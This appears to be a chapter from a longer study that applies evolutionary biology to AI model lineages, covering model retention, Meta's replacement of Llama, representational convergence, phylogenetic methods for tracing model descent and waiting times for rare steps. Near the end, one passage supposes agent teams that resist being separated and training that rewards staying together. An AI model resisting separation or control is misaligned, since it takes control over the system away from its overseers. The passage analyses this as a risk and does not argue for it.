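*State of AI* (2026) provides some evidence on whether users stay with the first model that meets their needs. It groups OpenRouter's users by the month they began using a model and tracks how many return. About 40 per cent of those who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active in the fifth month, a much higher proportion than in later groups. The launch-month group stayed with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini while all later groups soon dwindled, and no group stayed with Llama 4 Maverick.

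*State of AI* compares this to Cinderella's slipper. People try each new model on a problem that earlier models could not solve, and when one works, they build their software around it and have little reason to switch. In this explanation, both quality and timing matter, because the model must be the best available when it appears. Alternatively, people who adopt a model at launch may differ from later adopters, perhaps because they have larger projects. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and later returned, which looks more like deliberate comparison than inertia.

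Price seems to have little effect on these choices. *State of AI* compared models on OpenRouter and found that those priced ten per cent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more. This probably understates how much users care about price, since expensive models are often better.

Many applications also rely on a single model. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), only 35.8 per cent of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month of its data. This could reflect lock-in, or developers could have tested several models and chosen the best. Neither set of figures covers customers who buy directly from AI companies, and OpenRouter's users may switch more readily because it offers many models in one place.

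### When owners end a line

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and replaced it a year later with Muse Spark. According to Khaleej Times' *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (2026), Llama 4 had fallen behind its rivals, so Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reorganised the company's AI staff. Meta said the new team had rebuilt its AI systems "from the ground up". In July, CNA reported that Meta expected an updated Muse Spark to replace the Llama models in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and its smart glasses.

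Selection and an owner's decision both contributed to this outcome. Poor performance gave Meta a reason to act, but Meta could have responded by improving Llama. It also chose not to publish the weights of its new flagship, although poor performance alone did not require this. Six months later it partly reversed this choice. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of a model with 816 billion weights on 15 October. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

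Whether the Llama lineage has ended depends on what counts as descent. LeMagIT's *Muse Spark* reports that the new team seems to have kept and improved the mixture-of-experts design that Meta first tried in Llama 4, in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network. Muse Spark may be a descendant of Llama if a lineage can continue through design, but it probably began a new line if descent requires inherited weights.

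Meta cannot withdraw the Llama weights that other people have downloaded. Developers were still building derivatives of Meta's models in February 2026, when Llama 4 was ten months old. An owner has much more control over a closed model. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After users complained, OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, but users could not have kept the model running themselves.

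### The case for convergence

If all good models eventually become alike, it matters less which lineages survive. In the 2024 paper *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that networks are moving towards a shared representation of the world. A network represents each picture or sentence internally as a list of numbers, and the researchers compared which items different networks treated as similar. Networks that performed better tended to agree more with each other, and better language models agreed more with networks trained on pictures. One explanation is that there are few good ways to represent the same world. However, agreement between language and picture networks reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1.

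Abilities have converged too. For example, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 only four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. This is weaker evidence than independent discovery would be, because DeepSeek already knew such a model was possible.

Biologists have a similar debate. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". Blount and colleagues agree that convergence is more common than biologists once thought, but they give two reasons for caution. Researchers can list the lineages that evolved a trait, but they rarely know how many others faced the same conditions without evolving it. Close relatives also converge more often than distant ones, partly because they inherit similar genes and ways of developing.

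Most AI models are close relatives because they are transformers trained on much of the same text. Their similarity may therefore reflect a shared origin as well as a limited number of good solutions. A stronger test would compare them with equally capable models that have a different design and little overlap in training data.

AI models that converge on the abilities developers test may still differ in other traits. Bacterial populations that become equally fit in one environment often perform differently in another. Similarly, two AI models with the same score on a programming test might behave very differently when a user asks for help with a crime.

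### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers can replay the training of small models much as biologists replay evolution. They could train the same model several times from different random starting weights to see how often a trait appears. If it appears in only some runs, they could restart training from weights saved at different stages and look for when the trait becomes likely. They could also train models with different histories on the same new data and check whether their differences disappear. These experiments could show whether a trait depends on a model's history, but not why customers or other developers chose one model over another.

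Changes in the market can help with that. The table shows what an observer would expect to see under each explanation alone.

| Why the lineage lasts | A clearly better rival appears | Switching becomes almost free |
|---|---|---|
| It is better | Users leave | Little change while it remains better |
| It was early | Existing users mostly stay | Users leave if a rival is better |
| Its owner keeps it | It continues while the owner supports it | Users may leave, but the owner can continue it |

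People choosing their first model have no old software to rewrite, so comparing their choices with those of long-standing users could also help show why an older model persists. If newcomers choose a newer rival while long-standing users stay with the older model, switching costs are probably keeping it in use. If both groups prefer the older model, it may be better, though newcomers may also want the tools that other users have built for it.

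The most useful evidence of why a model was retired is how much it was used before the owner announced the decision. A long decline would suggest that customers had already rejected it, while steady use would suggest that the owner had other reasons. Developers of closed models have these records but seldom publish them.

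## Reconstructing descent: methods from languages and technologies applied to AI models

Explaining why a lineage lasted requires knowing which models belong to it, and developers often do not disclose this. Fewer than 30 per cent of the models on Hugging Face name a parent, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025). Biologists have a similar problem because most ancestors of living species left no record, so they developed methods to infer family trees from similarities between living species. Other researchers have since applied these methods to languages, crafts and machines, and more recently to AI models.

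### How to infer a family tree

A researcher first chooses traits that vary and that descendants tend to keep. Suppose four models, A to D, each complete the same 20 sentences by adding one word to each sentence. The distance between two models is the number of sentences they complete differently.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 9 | 14 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
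| D | 9 | 14 | 7 | 0 |

A and C are the closest pair, but this may only be because neither has changed much. A better test is to split the four models into two pairs and add the distances within the pairs. Pairing A with B and C with D gives 7 + 7 = 14, while the other two pairings both give 18. In a tree with two pairs of close relatives, the correct pairing has the smallest sum because the paths within each pair do not cross the middle branch. A therefore belongs with B. The middle branch has (18 − 14)/2 = 2 changes, the branches to A and C have one each, and those to B and D have six each.

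Neighbour joining, a common method for larger groups, makes the same correction. It repeatedly joins the two members with the lowest value of

*Q*(*i*, *j*) = (*n* − 2)*d*(*i*, *j*) − *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ

Here *n* is the number of members, *d* is the distance between two of them, and *r* is a member's total distance from all the others. For A and B, *Q* is 2 × 7 − 20 − 30 = −36. For A and C, it is 2 × 4 − 20 − 20 = −32. *Q* is lower for A and B, so the method pairs A with B rather than C, even though C is closer to A.

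Other methods look for shared innovations. A and C agree on 16 sentences only because both kept their common ancestor's words. If the two changes on the middle branch happened in the ancestor of A and B, those models share two new words that C and D lack, which is better evidence of descent. Researchers add a more distant relative to the comparison to tell new words from old ones and to find where the tree begins. Without such a relative, or some other clue such as dates, the tree shows which models are closely related but not which came first.

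All these calculations assume that a tree is the right shape. When it fits perfectly, the two larger sums are equal, as they are here. A simple measure of the misfit is

δ = (largest sum − middle sum) / (largest sum − smallest sum)

This measure is 0 for a perfect tree and 1 when two pairings fit equally well. The table shows what happens if D's developer copies B's answers for some of the sentences on which only B had changed.

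| Answers D copies | A with B, C with D | A with C, B with D | A with D, B with C | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 1 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 17 | 15 | 21 | 0.67 |

After three copied answers out of 20, the method wrongly pairs B with D. The misfit also drops when the third answer is copied, so a moderate δ does not guarantee that the best-fitting tree is the true one. Researchers often check a tree by rebuilding it many times from random selections of traits and counting how often each branch reappears. This shows whether a branch depends on a few traits, but it cannot detect borrowing that affects many traits in the same way.

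### Languages, carpets and cornets

How much borrowing distorts a tree depends on the traits used to build it. English has taken more than half of its vocabulary from French and Latin, but only about six per cent of a standard list of 200 basic words. Russell Gray and Quentin Atkinson therefore used basic vocabulary in *Language-tree divergence times support the Anatolian theory of Indo-European origin* (2003). They recorded which of 87 languages had a word from each of 2,449 groups of related words. They dated some of the splits from historical evidence, allowed the rate of change to vary, and estimated that the languages' common ancestor was spoken between 7,800 and 9,800 years ago. This date was a better fit for the theory that early farmers spread the languages from Anatolia than for the rival theory that herders spread them from the steppe a few thousand years later.

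The estimated date for the origin of Indo-European depended on how the tree treated ancestors. In 2015 Will Chang and colleagues required languages such as Latin to be the ancestors of their modern descendants, rather than letting the computer place them on side branches. This produced a later date, which fitted the steppe theory. The same difficulty arises with AI models, because many parent models are still available alongside their descendants.

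Jamshid Tehrani and Mark Collard (2002) used textile designs woven by Turkmen tribes to compare branching descent with borrowing. They attributed about 70 per cent of the resemblances between the tribes' designs to branching descent before Russia conquered the region, and about 60 per cent afterwards. Women usually learned weaving from their mothers and married within their tribe, which helps explain why the designs fitted a tree so well. AI developers have no such barrier to borrowing, since staff change employers and publish their methods.

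Phylogenetic methods worked less well on musical instruments. In *Phylogenetics and Material Cultural Evolution* (2007), Ilya Temkin and Niles Eldredge compared inferred trees of cornets with the instrument's actual history, which is well documented in patents, catalogues and dated instruments, and found a poor match. Makers copied useful features from their rivals and could return to designs that others had abandoned. An extinct species cannot contribute genes to a living one, but AI developers also revive old ideas. The mixture-of-experts design, for example, dates from 1991, and Google researchers scaled it up for language models in 2017.

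Sergi Valverde and Ricard Solé accounted for borrowing by allowing each language to have several ancestors. In *Punctuated equilibrium in the large-scale evolution of programming languages* (2015), they built a network of about 350 programming languages from records of which had influenced which. New languages often combined parts of several older ones, and they tended to appear in bursts when new uses for computers opened up. Human languages also change in bursts. Atkinson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that bursts of change when languages split produced 10 to 33 per cent of the vocabulary differences within three large language families.

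The rates at which models appear and disappear can be estimated without a tree. Erik Gjesfjeld and colleagues (2016) did this for American cars and trucks by applying a method for analysing fossils to the years each model was in production between 1896 and 2014. Both rates fell about fourfold, and over the last thirty years of that period more models disappeared than appeared. Competition between models explained these changes better than oil prices or economic growth did. Release and retirement dates are public for most frontier AI models, so a similar study could include closed models, although it would have far fewer cases.

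### PhyloLM

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a measure of genetic distance between populations to language models. A gene can have several variants, called alleles, and two populations are close if the same alleles are common in both. In PhyloLM a prompt plays the part of a gene, the possible next tokens are its alleles, and a model is a population. The similarity between models 1 and 2 is

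*S* = Σ*P*₁*P*₂ / √(Σ*P*₁² × Σ*P*₂²)

*P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to a token after a prompt, and each sum covers every token and every prompt. The distance is −ln *S*. For example, if one model gives the only two possible continuations of a single prompt probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, *S* is 0.56/0.595 ≈ 0.94 and the distance is 0.06.

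The prompts were fragments of mathematical text or computer code, 20 to 100 characters long. Yax and colleagues chose recent test material, partly because all models complete a very familiar phrase in the same way. They found that 128 prompts with 32 samples each balanced cost and precision well. Models divide text into tokens differently, so one might produce "Biden" as a single token and another as "Bi" and "den". To avoid counting these as different answers, Yax and colleagues compared the first four characters of each continuation.

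The first test of the method used five models with a documented history, all descended from the French company Mistral's 7B model. Neighbour joining recovered their tree exactly with the mathematical prompts. With the code prompts, it recovered the branches but misplaced the root.

Yax and colleagues then ran PhyloLM on 111 open and 45 closed models. Most families, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom, formed clear clusters. However, OPT, Pythia and Falcon were mixed together, although different organisations had trained them. They point out that all three learned from versions of the same large collection of web pages. The method therefore seems to pick up shared training data as well as shared weights. This makes it useful for studying how alike models are, but a cluster cannot by itself show that one model descends from another.

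The distances also predicted scores on six standard tests. A simple statistical model, trained on the distances and scores of all the open families except one, predicted the scores of the missing family, and this was repeated for each family. The predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.68 on average and accounted for about 48 per cent of the variation between models. The average correlation within single families was 0.64, so the method also picked up differences between models in the same family.

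The distances predict ability even in a family the statistical model has never seen, so models of similar ability must have something in common apart from their parents. Goel and colleagues' finding that stronger models make more similar mistakes suggests the same. Two unrelated frontier models could therefore sit close together on the tree because both are capable, which makes it harder to read the distances as ancestry.

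### Later methods that use outputs

In *LLM DNA* (2025), Wu, Zhao and colleagues compared models by the meaning of their whole responses instead of by single tokens. They gave 305 open models the same 600 prompts, converted each response to numbers that represent its meaning, and compressed the results into one short list of numbers per model. They tested the method on 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face records as related and 83 random pairs. Given one related and one unrelated pair, the method ranked the related pair higher about 99 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for PhyloLM. It worked equally well when the prompts were strings of random words.

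This test was fairly easy, because a parent and child are easier to distinguish from two random models than from two cousins. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) used far less text and found that outputs revealed less about descent. It compared the probabilities that models gave to single-token answers. Among 163 models with at least one relative in the sample, the nearest neighbour belonged to the right family 59.5 per cent of the time, against 18.4 per cent by chance. But when the whole tree was cut into 19 groups, the groups matched the families hardly better than chance, scoring 0.023 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, partly because the study had put unrelated developers together in a category called "other". Even so, outputs seem better for identifying a model's close relatives than for showing how large families fit together.

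Wu and colleagues also built a tree with neighbour joining. It broadly followed the order in which models appeared, with older designs at one end, although the method did not use release dates. They suggest from its branch lengths that the Qwen and Gemma families evolve faster than Llama. The evidence is weak, because a long branch could mean either fast change or a long time. They also placed the root halfway along the longest path in the tree, which is reliable only if different branches change at similar speeds.

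Another of their experiments shows why distance is a poor clock. Fine-tuning a Llama model on ten mathematics problems moved it 0.69 units from the original, and fine-tuning it on 10,000 moved it only 0.80.

### Finding the parent

The distance from model A to model B is the same as from B to A, so distances cannot identify the parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) found a clue to the parent in the effects of fine-tuning, which makes a model assign higher probabilities to the examples it learned from. The model's descendants inherit some of this effect.

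Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics and then fine-tunes the result on translation. The final model assigns higher probabilities than its parent to the translation examples only, and higher probabilities than its grandparent, the base model, to the examples for both tasks. A sibling fine-tuned from the same parent on summaries would do worse than the final model on translation and better on summaries. The researchers scored each possible parent by taking the largest gain across tasks and subtracting either the second-largest gain or the largest loss, whichever is bigger. If training on each task raises that task's measure by 0.5 and affects no others, the true parent scores 0.5, while the grandparent and the sibling score 0. A computer then finds the tree with the highest total score.

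The investigators tested the method on 25 trees of seven or nine models that they had made themselves. It chose the right parent 74 per cent of the time when they used the actual training examples, and 56 per cent when they used similar examples that the models had not seen. Guessing would succeed at most 17 per cent of the time. But the test was simpler than most real cases would be, because the investigators knew which model was the root and which tasks the developers had used, no model was missing, and no model had two parents.

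Descent is much easier to reconstruct with access to the weights. On the same 25 trees, a simple comparison of weights identified every parent-child pair, but not which model was the parent. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay close to its parent's.

Horwitz and colleagues used weights to reconstruct real model families from Hugging Face, and upload dates to determine which models were the parents. The parent was uploaded first in 99.7 per cent of more than 400,000 documented relationships. They also added rules based on developers' habits. For example, people often upload compressed copies of a model but almost never build on them, so the method does not treat such copies as parents. It found the right parents for 79 to 85 per cent of models in three families, compared with 19 to 51 per cent for an earlier method that tried to infer the direction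 of descent from the weights.

Weights are much less informative about how base models are related. The neurons in a network have no natural order, so two networks trained from different random starting points can do similar things with their neurons arranged quite differently. Comparing their weights number by number then reveals little. Weights can show that someone fine-tuned a Qwen model, but not that someone trained a new base model on an older model's answers.

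### The atlas and its missing ancestors

Horwitz and colleagues use these methods to fill gaps in what they call the Model Atlas, a map in which each point is a model and each arrow is a change to its weights. A point can have several incoming arrows, because developers sometimes merge models. Their published map covers about 63,000 models from Hugging Face. Merging was about 35 times as common among language models as among models that handle images.

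In a larger sample from the atlas, about 55 per cent of language models were one step from a base model, and just over five per cent were at least five steps away. Derivatives can therefore accumulate generations faster than OpenAI's models, which went through eleven in three and a half years, but most lines of derivatives end after very few.

Of the 33,870 models that others named as a parent, 1,612 were no longer on the site. One was a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which 3,038 models named as a parent. Manlio De Domenico, who describes the atlas in his newsletter Complexity Thoughts, warns that such gaps in the record need not be real breaks in descent. He also distinguishes ancestry from function, because models with the same ancestor can come to behave differently and unrelated models can come to behave alike. The atlas mainly records ancestry, but researchers can add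 measurements of behaviour to it.

### Siblings that resemble each other more than their parent

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), the largest study of model families, collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. It treated each model's metadata (such as its licence, languages and task) and its model card, a description for users, as the model's genes. It did not examine weights or behaviour. The main analysis used only fine-tuned models and left out merges, so that every model had one parent.

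Models from the same family had more similar records than random pairs, as expected. More surprisingly, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would make them resemble each other less. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and two children each change ten at random. The children usually differ from each other in 18 or 19 traits, but each differs from the parent in only ten. If instead both children make the same eight changes and two different ones each, they differ from each other in only four.

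Laufer and colleagues conclude that change in these families is fast and directed. This is probably true of the records, but some of the similarity may come from the website and its software. A fine-tuned model's metadata can include a tag naming its parent. Siblings share this tag but their parent lacks it, so it would make siblings look more alike unless the researchers removed it. About 30 per cent of derivatives have model cards with phrases such as "automatically generated", which suggests many developers use the same templates.

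Licences provide a clearer example of directed change, since each model lists only one. The licence changed in 14.98 per cent of the 320,065 cases in which a parent and child both had one recorded. For each pair of common licences, change was more frequent in one direction than the other. A single ordering of the licences, chosen to match as many of these directions as possible, matched 132 of 140, or 94 per cent. It matched a smaller share of the individual changes, 84 per cent, because some developers switched in the less common direction.

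An order chosen to fit the data would match more than half of the trends even if their directions were random, but 94 per cent is too high for that to be the whole explanation. The order runs broadly from companies' own licences, such as those for Gemma and Llama, to permissive ones that allow almost any use. Some of these licence changes may breach the parent model's licence. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers care more about openness than about the risk of legal action, though some may have picked a familiar licence from a menu without reading the parent's terms.

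Fine-tuned models also tended to list fewer languages than their parents, often only English, and their model cards were about half as long. A model may still know a language missing from its list, because the developer may have tested it only in English. These results describe how people label and document models, so a study of honesty or refusal would need to compare the models' behaviour.

### Which biological assumptions fail

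Many tree-building methods assume that each member has one parent. This holds for most documented derivatives, but fails for merged models and for models trained on another company's outputs. It hardly applies to a new base model, which may draw on data and methods from a dozen earlier ones. Networks like Valverde and Solé's can represent several parents, but they depend on someone having recorded the influences, and AI companies often keep such information secret.

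The assumption that changes are random is even less realistic. Developers deliberately make similar changes to unrelated models, such as training them to solve mathematical problems or to refuse dangerous requests. A tree built from these traits could group models by their developers' goals rather than by descent. Linguists reduce a similar problem by choosing traits that people have little reason to change on purpose, such as the words for "hand" and "water". The AI equivalent might be odd habits that bring no advantage, like a preference for one of two equally good words. Further training can erase such habits, and training on another model's answers can spread them, so they would be weaker evidence of descent than basic vocabulary is.

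Methods from the study of languages handle uneven rates of change better. Gray and Atkinson allowed rates to differ between branches and tied some splits to known dates. Researchers have even better dates for AI models, because developers announce most releases. But a method that lets rates vary smoothly would still work poorly for a model that covers most of its distance from its parent in the first ten training examples. It would be safer to use the dates to order the models and draw no conclusions from branch lengths.

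Outsiders can study closed frontier models almost only through their outputs. These outputs are harder to compare than those of open models, because the company may add hidden instructions to each prompt. Only 14 of the 45 closed models in PhyloLM could be prompted without such additions, so Yax and colleagues analysed the other 31 separately. Wu and colleagues say their method could also work on closed models, but they tested it only on open ones. Ogawa and colleagues' method needs the exact probabilities a model assigns to a chosen text, which companies do not always provide.

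Trees of frontier models are therefore more useful for estimating how similar the models are than for counting lines of descent. Similarity may be enough to judge whether several models are likely to fail together. Studying inheritance requires stronger evidence, such as the shared mistakes that scholars have long used to trace the copying of medieval manuscripts. Kim and colleagues found similar evidence in a Google model and a Writer model, which gave nearly identical wrong answers. These answers suggest a connection, but they don't show whether one model learned from the other or both learned from a third. Release dates could narrow the possibilities, unless the common source was an unreleased model.

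## Waiting times for rare evolutionary steps

A family tree records the steps that lineages have already taken, but it gives little idea of how long a population will wait for a step that no member has taken yet.

### One useful change

In a population of *N* members, a useful change appears about *N*μ times per generation, where μ is its chance of appearing in any one birth. Only a fraction *u* of these copies, the fixation probability, would go on to take over. The expected wait in generations is therefore about

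1 / (*N* × μ × *u*)

Suppose a change gives a five per cent advantage and appears in one of every thousand new models. With eight lineages, its probability of fixation, *u*, is about 0.17, so the wait is more than 700 generations, or more than two centuries at OpenAI's average of one main release every 115 days. In a population of a million, the same change would appear a thousand times in every generation, and about 95 of those copies would escape early loss.

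Now suppose engineers look for the change and find it in one new model out of four. The wait among eight lineages then falls to about three generations. Design affects the formula mainly by raising μ.

In *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022), Michael Lynch puts effective population size at about 10⁴ for some vertebrates and nearly 10⁹ for some bacteria. Bacteria also reproduce at least once a day, while vertebrates and land plants generally take between 100 and 10,000 days. But species with large populations have lower mutation rates, which cancels much of their advantage per generation.

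The formula gives only an average. Over a period that averages one such change, a population has a 37 per cent chance of getting none and a 26 per cent chance of getting two or more. Luck alone may therefore explain why one developer's models acquire an ability and a rival's do not.

The formula also assumes that one useful change finishes spreading before the next one starts. According to Lynch's chapter, this requires fewer than about one useful change per hundred generations. When changes are more frequent, carriers of different improvements compete, and the rate of adaptation may rise only with the logarithm of *N*. AI developers introduce improvements far too often for the assumption to hold, but unlike clonal bacteria, they can copy one another's improvements.

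### When the first change does not pay

Some evolutionary steps need two changes, and the first is useless or harmful without the second. For example, a cell gains nothing from a new receptor until something produces the molecule it detects. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) calculates how long populations take to make such steps.

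In a small population, the first change usually has to take over by luck. A neutral change appears *N*μ₀ times per generation, and each copy has a 1/*N* chance of taking over. *N* cancels out, so the wait for this stage is 1/μ₀ generations whatever the population's size. The second change must then appear and spread.

A large population can skip the first takeover. The descendants of a neutral variant usually die out within a few generations, but with a chance of about 1/*T* they last for *T* generations and grow to about *T* members. Such a family produces about *T*² births. Each birth has a chance μ₁*s* of bringing a second change that goes on to take over, where *s* is the advantage of having both. The family will therefore probably succeed if *T* reaches 1/√(μ₁*s*), and any one copy of the first change has a chance of about √(μ₁*s*) of founding such a family. The expected wait is

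1 / (*N*μ₀√(μ₁*s*))

Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling. It requires a population well above 1/√(μ₁*s*), because otherwise the family would fill the population before producing the second change. If the first change is distinctly harmful, reducing fitness by δ, its carriers rarely number more than about 1/δ, and the chance of success per copy falls to about μ₁*s*/δ.

The table applies these results to changes that each appear once in ten million births and together give a ten per cent advantage. For comparison, the second column shows the wait when a single change gives the whole advantage. All waits are in generations.

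| Population | One useful change | Two changes, first neutral | Two changes, first costs 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million | 11 million | 18 million |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 million | About 7 billion |
| 1 million | 100 | 110,000 | 10 million |
| 1 billion | Less than 1 | About 1,300 | 10,000 |

The waiting times in the last column do not fall steadily as population size increases. In a population of 100, drift is strong enough to carry a slightly harmful change to fixation. A population of 1,000 is large enough for selection to remove the change, but too small to produce the second change first. In a population of a billion cells, selection still removes carriers of the first change, but new carriers appear so often that some soon acquire the second. In *The Rate of Establishment of Complex Adaptations*, Lynch and Abegg (2010) likewise found that very large populations acquire such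 adaptations fastest, even when the intermediate steps are harmful.

Needing more changes for an adaptation also delays a very large population less than one might expect. By Weissman's formula, an adaptation that needs three changes takes only about 30 times as long as one that needs two, given the same mutation rates and neutral intermediate steps.

Splitting a population can also shorten the wait. Bitbol and Schwab found in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (2014) that a divided population can cross a fitness valley as quickly as its fastest group, provided that each group is small enough to fix the changes one at a time. If ten isolated groups have equal chances, the fastest takes on average a tenth as long as a single group would. AI developers that kept their methods secret would resemble such groups, though staff and data move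 between real companies.

### Trials in biology and in AI

Whitman, Coleman and Wiebe estimated in *Prokaryotes* (1998) that 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and archaea are alive on Earth and that they produce 1.7 × 10³⁰ new cells a year.

A comparable total for AI depends on assumptions. Hugging Face gained about 530,000 public repositories between January and August 2026, a rate of nearly a million a year. If there are a hundred unpublished training runs for each repository, including failed experiments and companies' private work, the total is about 10⁸ runs a year. If six frontier developers each complete 1,000 experimental runs a week, the frontier total is about 300,000 a year, with most runs on models much smaller than the ones they release.

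| Kind of trial | Number a year |
|---|---|
| New bacterial and archaeal cells | 1.7 × 10³⁰ |
| AI training runs of all sizes (assumed) | 10⁸ |
| Experimental runs at frontier developers (assumed) | 3 × 10⁵ |
| Frontier model releases (assumed) | 12 |

The AI totals could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without much affecting the comparison. Bacteria and archaea have about 10²² times as many births as AI has training runs. Even a single tube in Ratcliff's yeast experiments produced about a billion cells a day, ten times the number of training runs assumed for AI in a year. If a million weight adjustments in every run were counted as separate trials, bacteria and archaea would still have about 10¹⁶ times as many births as AI has trials.

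Most bacterial births, however, were not trials of any particular step. The eukaryotic cell, for example, probably needed a certain kind of archaeon to live beside a certain kind of bacterium, and most cells had no such neighbour. More trials also don't help if a necessary condition is missing. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (Turney, 2018) separates the conditions that make a transition possible from those that make it likely. The first group includes a way for separate units to fuse and a way to make the parts cooperate, while a large population belongs to the second. If AI agents had no way to reproduce as a group, running more of them would not produce a new individual.

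### How much design can make up

How many trials a search needs depends heavily on whether partial progress is rewarded. Suppose the goal is a particular sequence of 20 letters. Guessing all 20 at random would take about 2 × 10²⁸ attempts, which is roughly the number of cells the world's bacteria and archaea produce in four days. If someone marks the correct letters after each attempt and the guesser keeps them, the search takes about 92 attempts. Doubling the length to 40 letters then adds only 17 or 18 attempts.

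Claus Wilke's blog post *A critique of Chatterjee et al* (2014) argues that evolution needs only logarithmic time to adapt when every improvement leads towards a single best solution. A shortfall of 10²² trials may therefore hardly matter for programming, where a developer can count how many tests a model's code passes. It matters much more when two changes help only in combination, because finding the first then doesn't improve the test results.

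Developers can get round some of these gaps by making several changes at once. *Punctuated mutagenesis promotes multi-step evolutionary adaptation in human cancers* reports that bursts of mutation substantially speed up adaptation through tunnelling, and a new AI model resembles such a burst. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of changes combined. A list of 1,000 possible changes contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. At 300,000 experiments a year, frontier developers could test every pair in under two years, but testing every set of three would take more than 500 years. To search beyond pairs, they need some understanding of which changes work well together.

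People can also keep funding a line of models that performs worse than its rivals if they expect it to improve later, which natural selection cannot do. In Harris's model of self-designing programs, a program's own performance does not determine the success of its descendants, so keeping a weaker line can be worthwhile.

Design makes up for the small number of trials only when someone is aiming for a particular step or one close to it. A company may want a team of agents that divides its work well, but it probably does not want a team that resists being separated. If that resistance required several accidental changes, each useless alone, design would not offset the small number of trials. Resistance would be much more likely to arise if training for teamwork also rewarded agents for staying together.

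### Complexity in small populations

Lynch's work on genomes suggests that a small population can also favour complexity. In *The Origins of Genome Complexity* (2003), he and John Conery argued that many features of complex genomes began as slightly harmful additions that selection in small populations was too weak to remove. Some later became useful. For example, introns are sequences that a cell must cut out before it can use a gene's instructions. They add chances for error but also let a cell make several proteins from one gene.

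A mutation that reduces fitness by one part in 100,000 is almost neutral in a species with an Ne of 10,000, but selection removes it in a bacterium with an Ne of a billion. Lynch's chapter reports that more than 95 per cent of a typical bacterial genome codes for proteins, while in many multicellular species more than 95 per cent of the genome is noncoding and has no function. Lynch cautions that nobody knows exactly how common mutations with such tiny effects are.

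Large, complex animals are bound to be less numerous than bacteria, so the link between small populations and complex genomes does not by itself show that small populations caused the complexity. In *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance*, Matheson, Hernández and colleagues (2025) propose that a high rate of harmful mutation, rather than a small population, may explain why genomes grew. Each new human carries roughly two to ten new harmful mutations. In the paper's simulations, many slightly harmful mutations became fixed, and a few beneficial ones with larger effects made up for the damage.

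*Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations of Digital Organisms* notes that much of the experimental evidence that selection builds complex traits comes from large populations under strong selection. These experiments reveal little about what drift might do in populations of fewer than 10,000.

### Hard steps or late opportunities

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that human evolution depended on very improbable steps. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 4.6 billion years old, roughly halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. Carter saw no reason why intelligent observers should usually take about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If they usually evolved much faster, he reasoned, humans should have appeared earlier in Earth's history. He concluded that they usually take much longer than a star's lifetime, and that humans evolved through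 exceptional luck.

The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. On planets where all the steps succeed, the last one therefore comes on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the habitable period. With one hard step, that average is halfway, which fits Carter's estimate of one or two steps. Mills and colleagues cite later estimates that the biosphere, or at least its land plants, will die out 1.0 to 1.9 billion years from now. On those estimates, humans appeared 70 to 80 per cent of the way through, which suggests more steps.

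In 2021, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues extended the argument with a statistical model of when several transitions occurred. They concluded that the expected waits probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

The fairly even spacing of the proposed steps seems to support this view, but we can't infer from it how hard each step was. Suppose one step takes 100 billion years on average and another takes ten trillion. On the rare planets where both happen within five billion years, the two waits are nearly equal on average, because a planet where either took much longer is not in the sample.

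Mills and colleagues argue that changes in the environment could have determined the dates instead. The atmosphere had almost no oxygen until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, so animals could not have evolved in the first half of the Earth's history. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably contained that much only for the last nine per cent of that history.

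A step that seems to have happened once may have happened several times. Photosynthetic bodies in algae and plants long looked like the result of a single merger, but the amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* acquired similar bodies from a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the *Paulinella* group had lived and died out a billion years ago, its fossils would almost certainly not have revealed a second origin.

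In other cases, the first lineage to succeed may have kept others from succeeding later, by occupying the available habitat or by changing it. Photosynthesis, for instance, added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the conditions in which life began.

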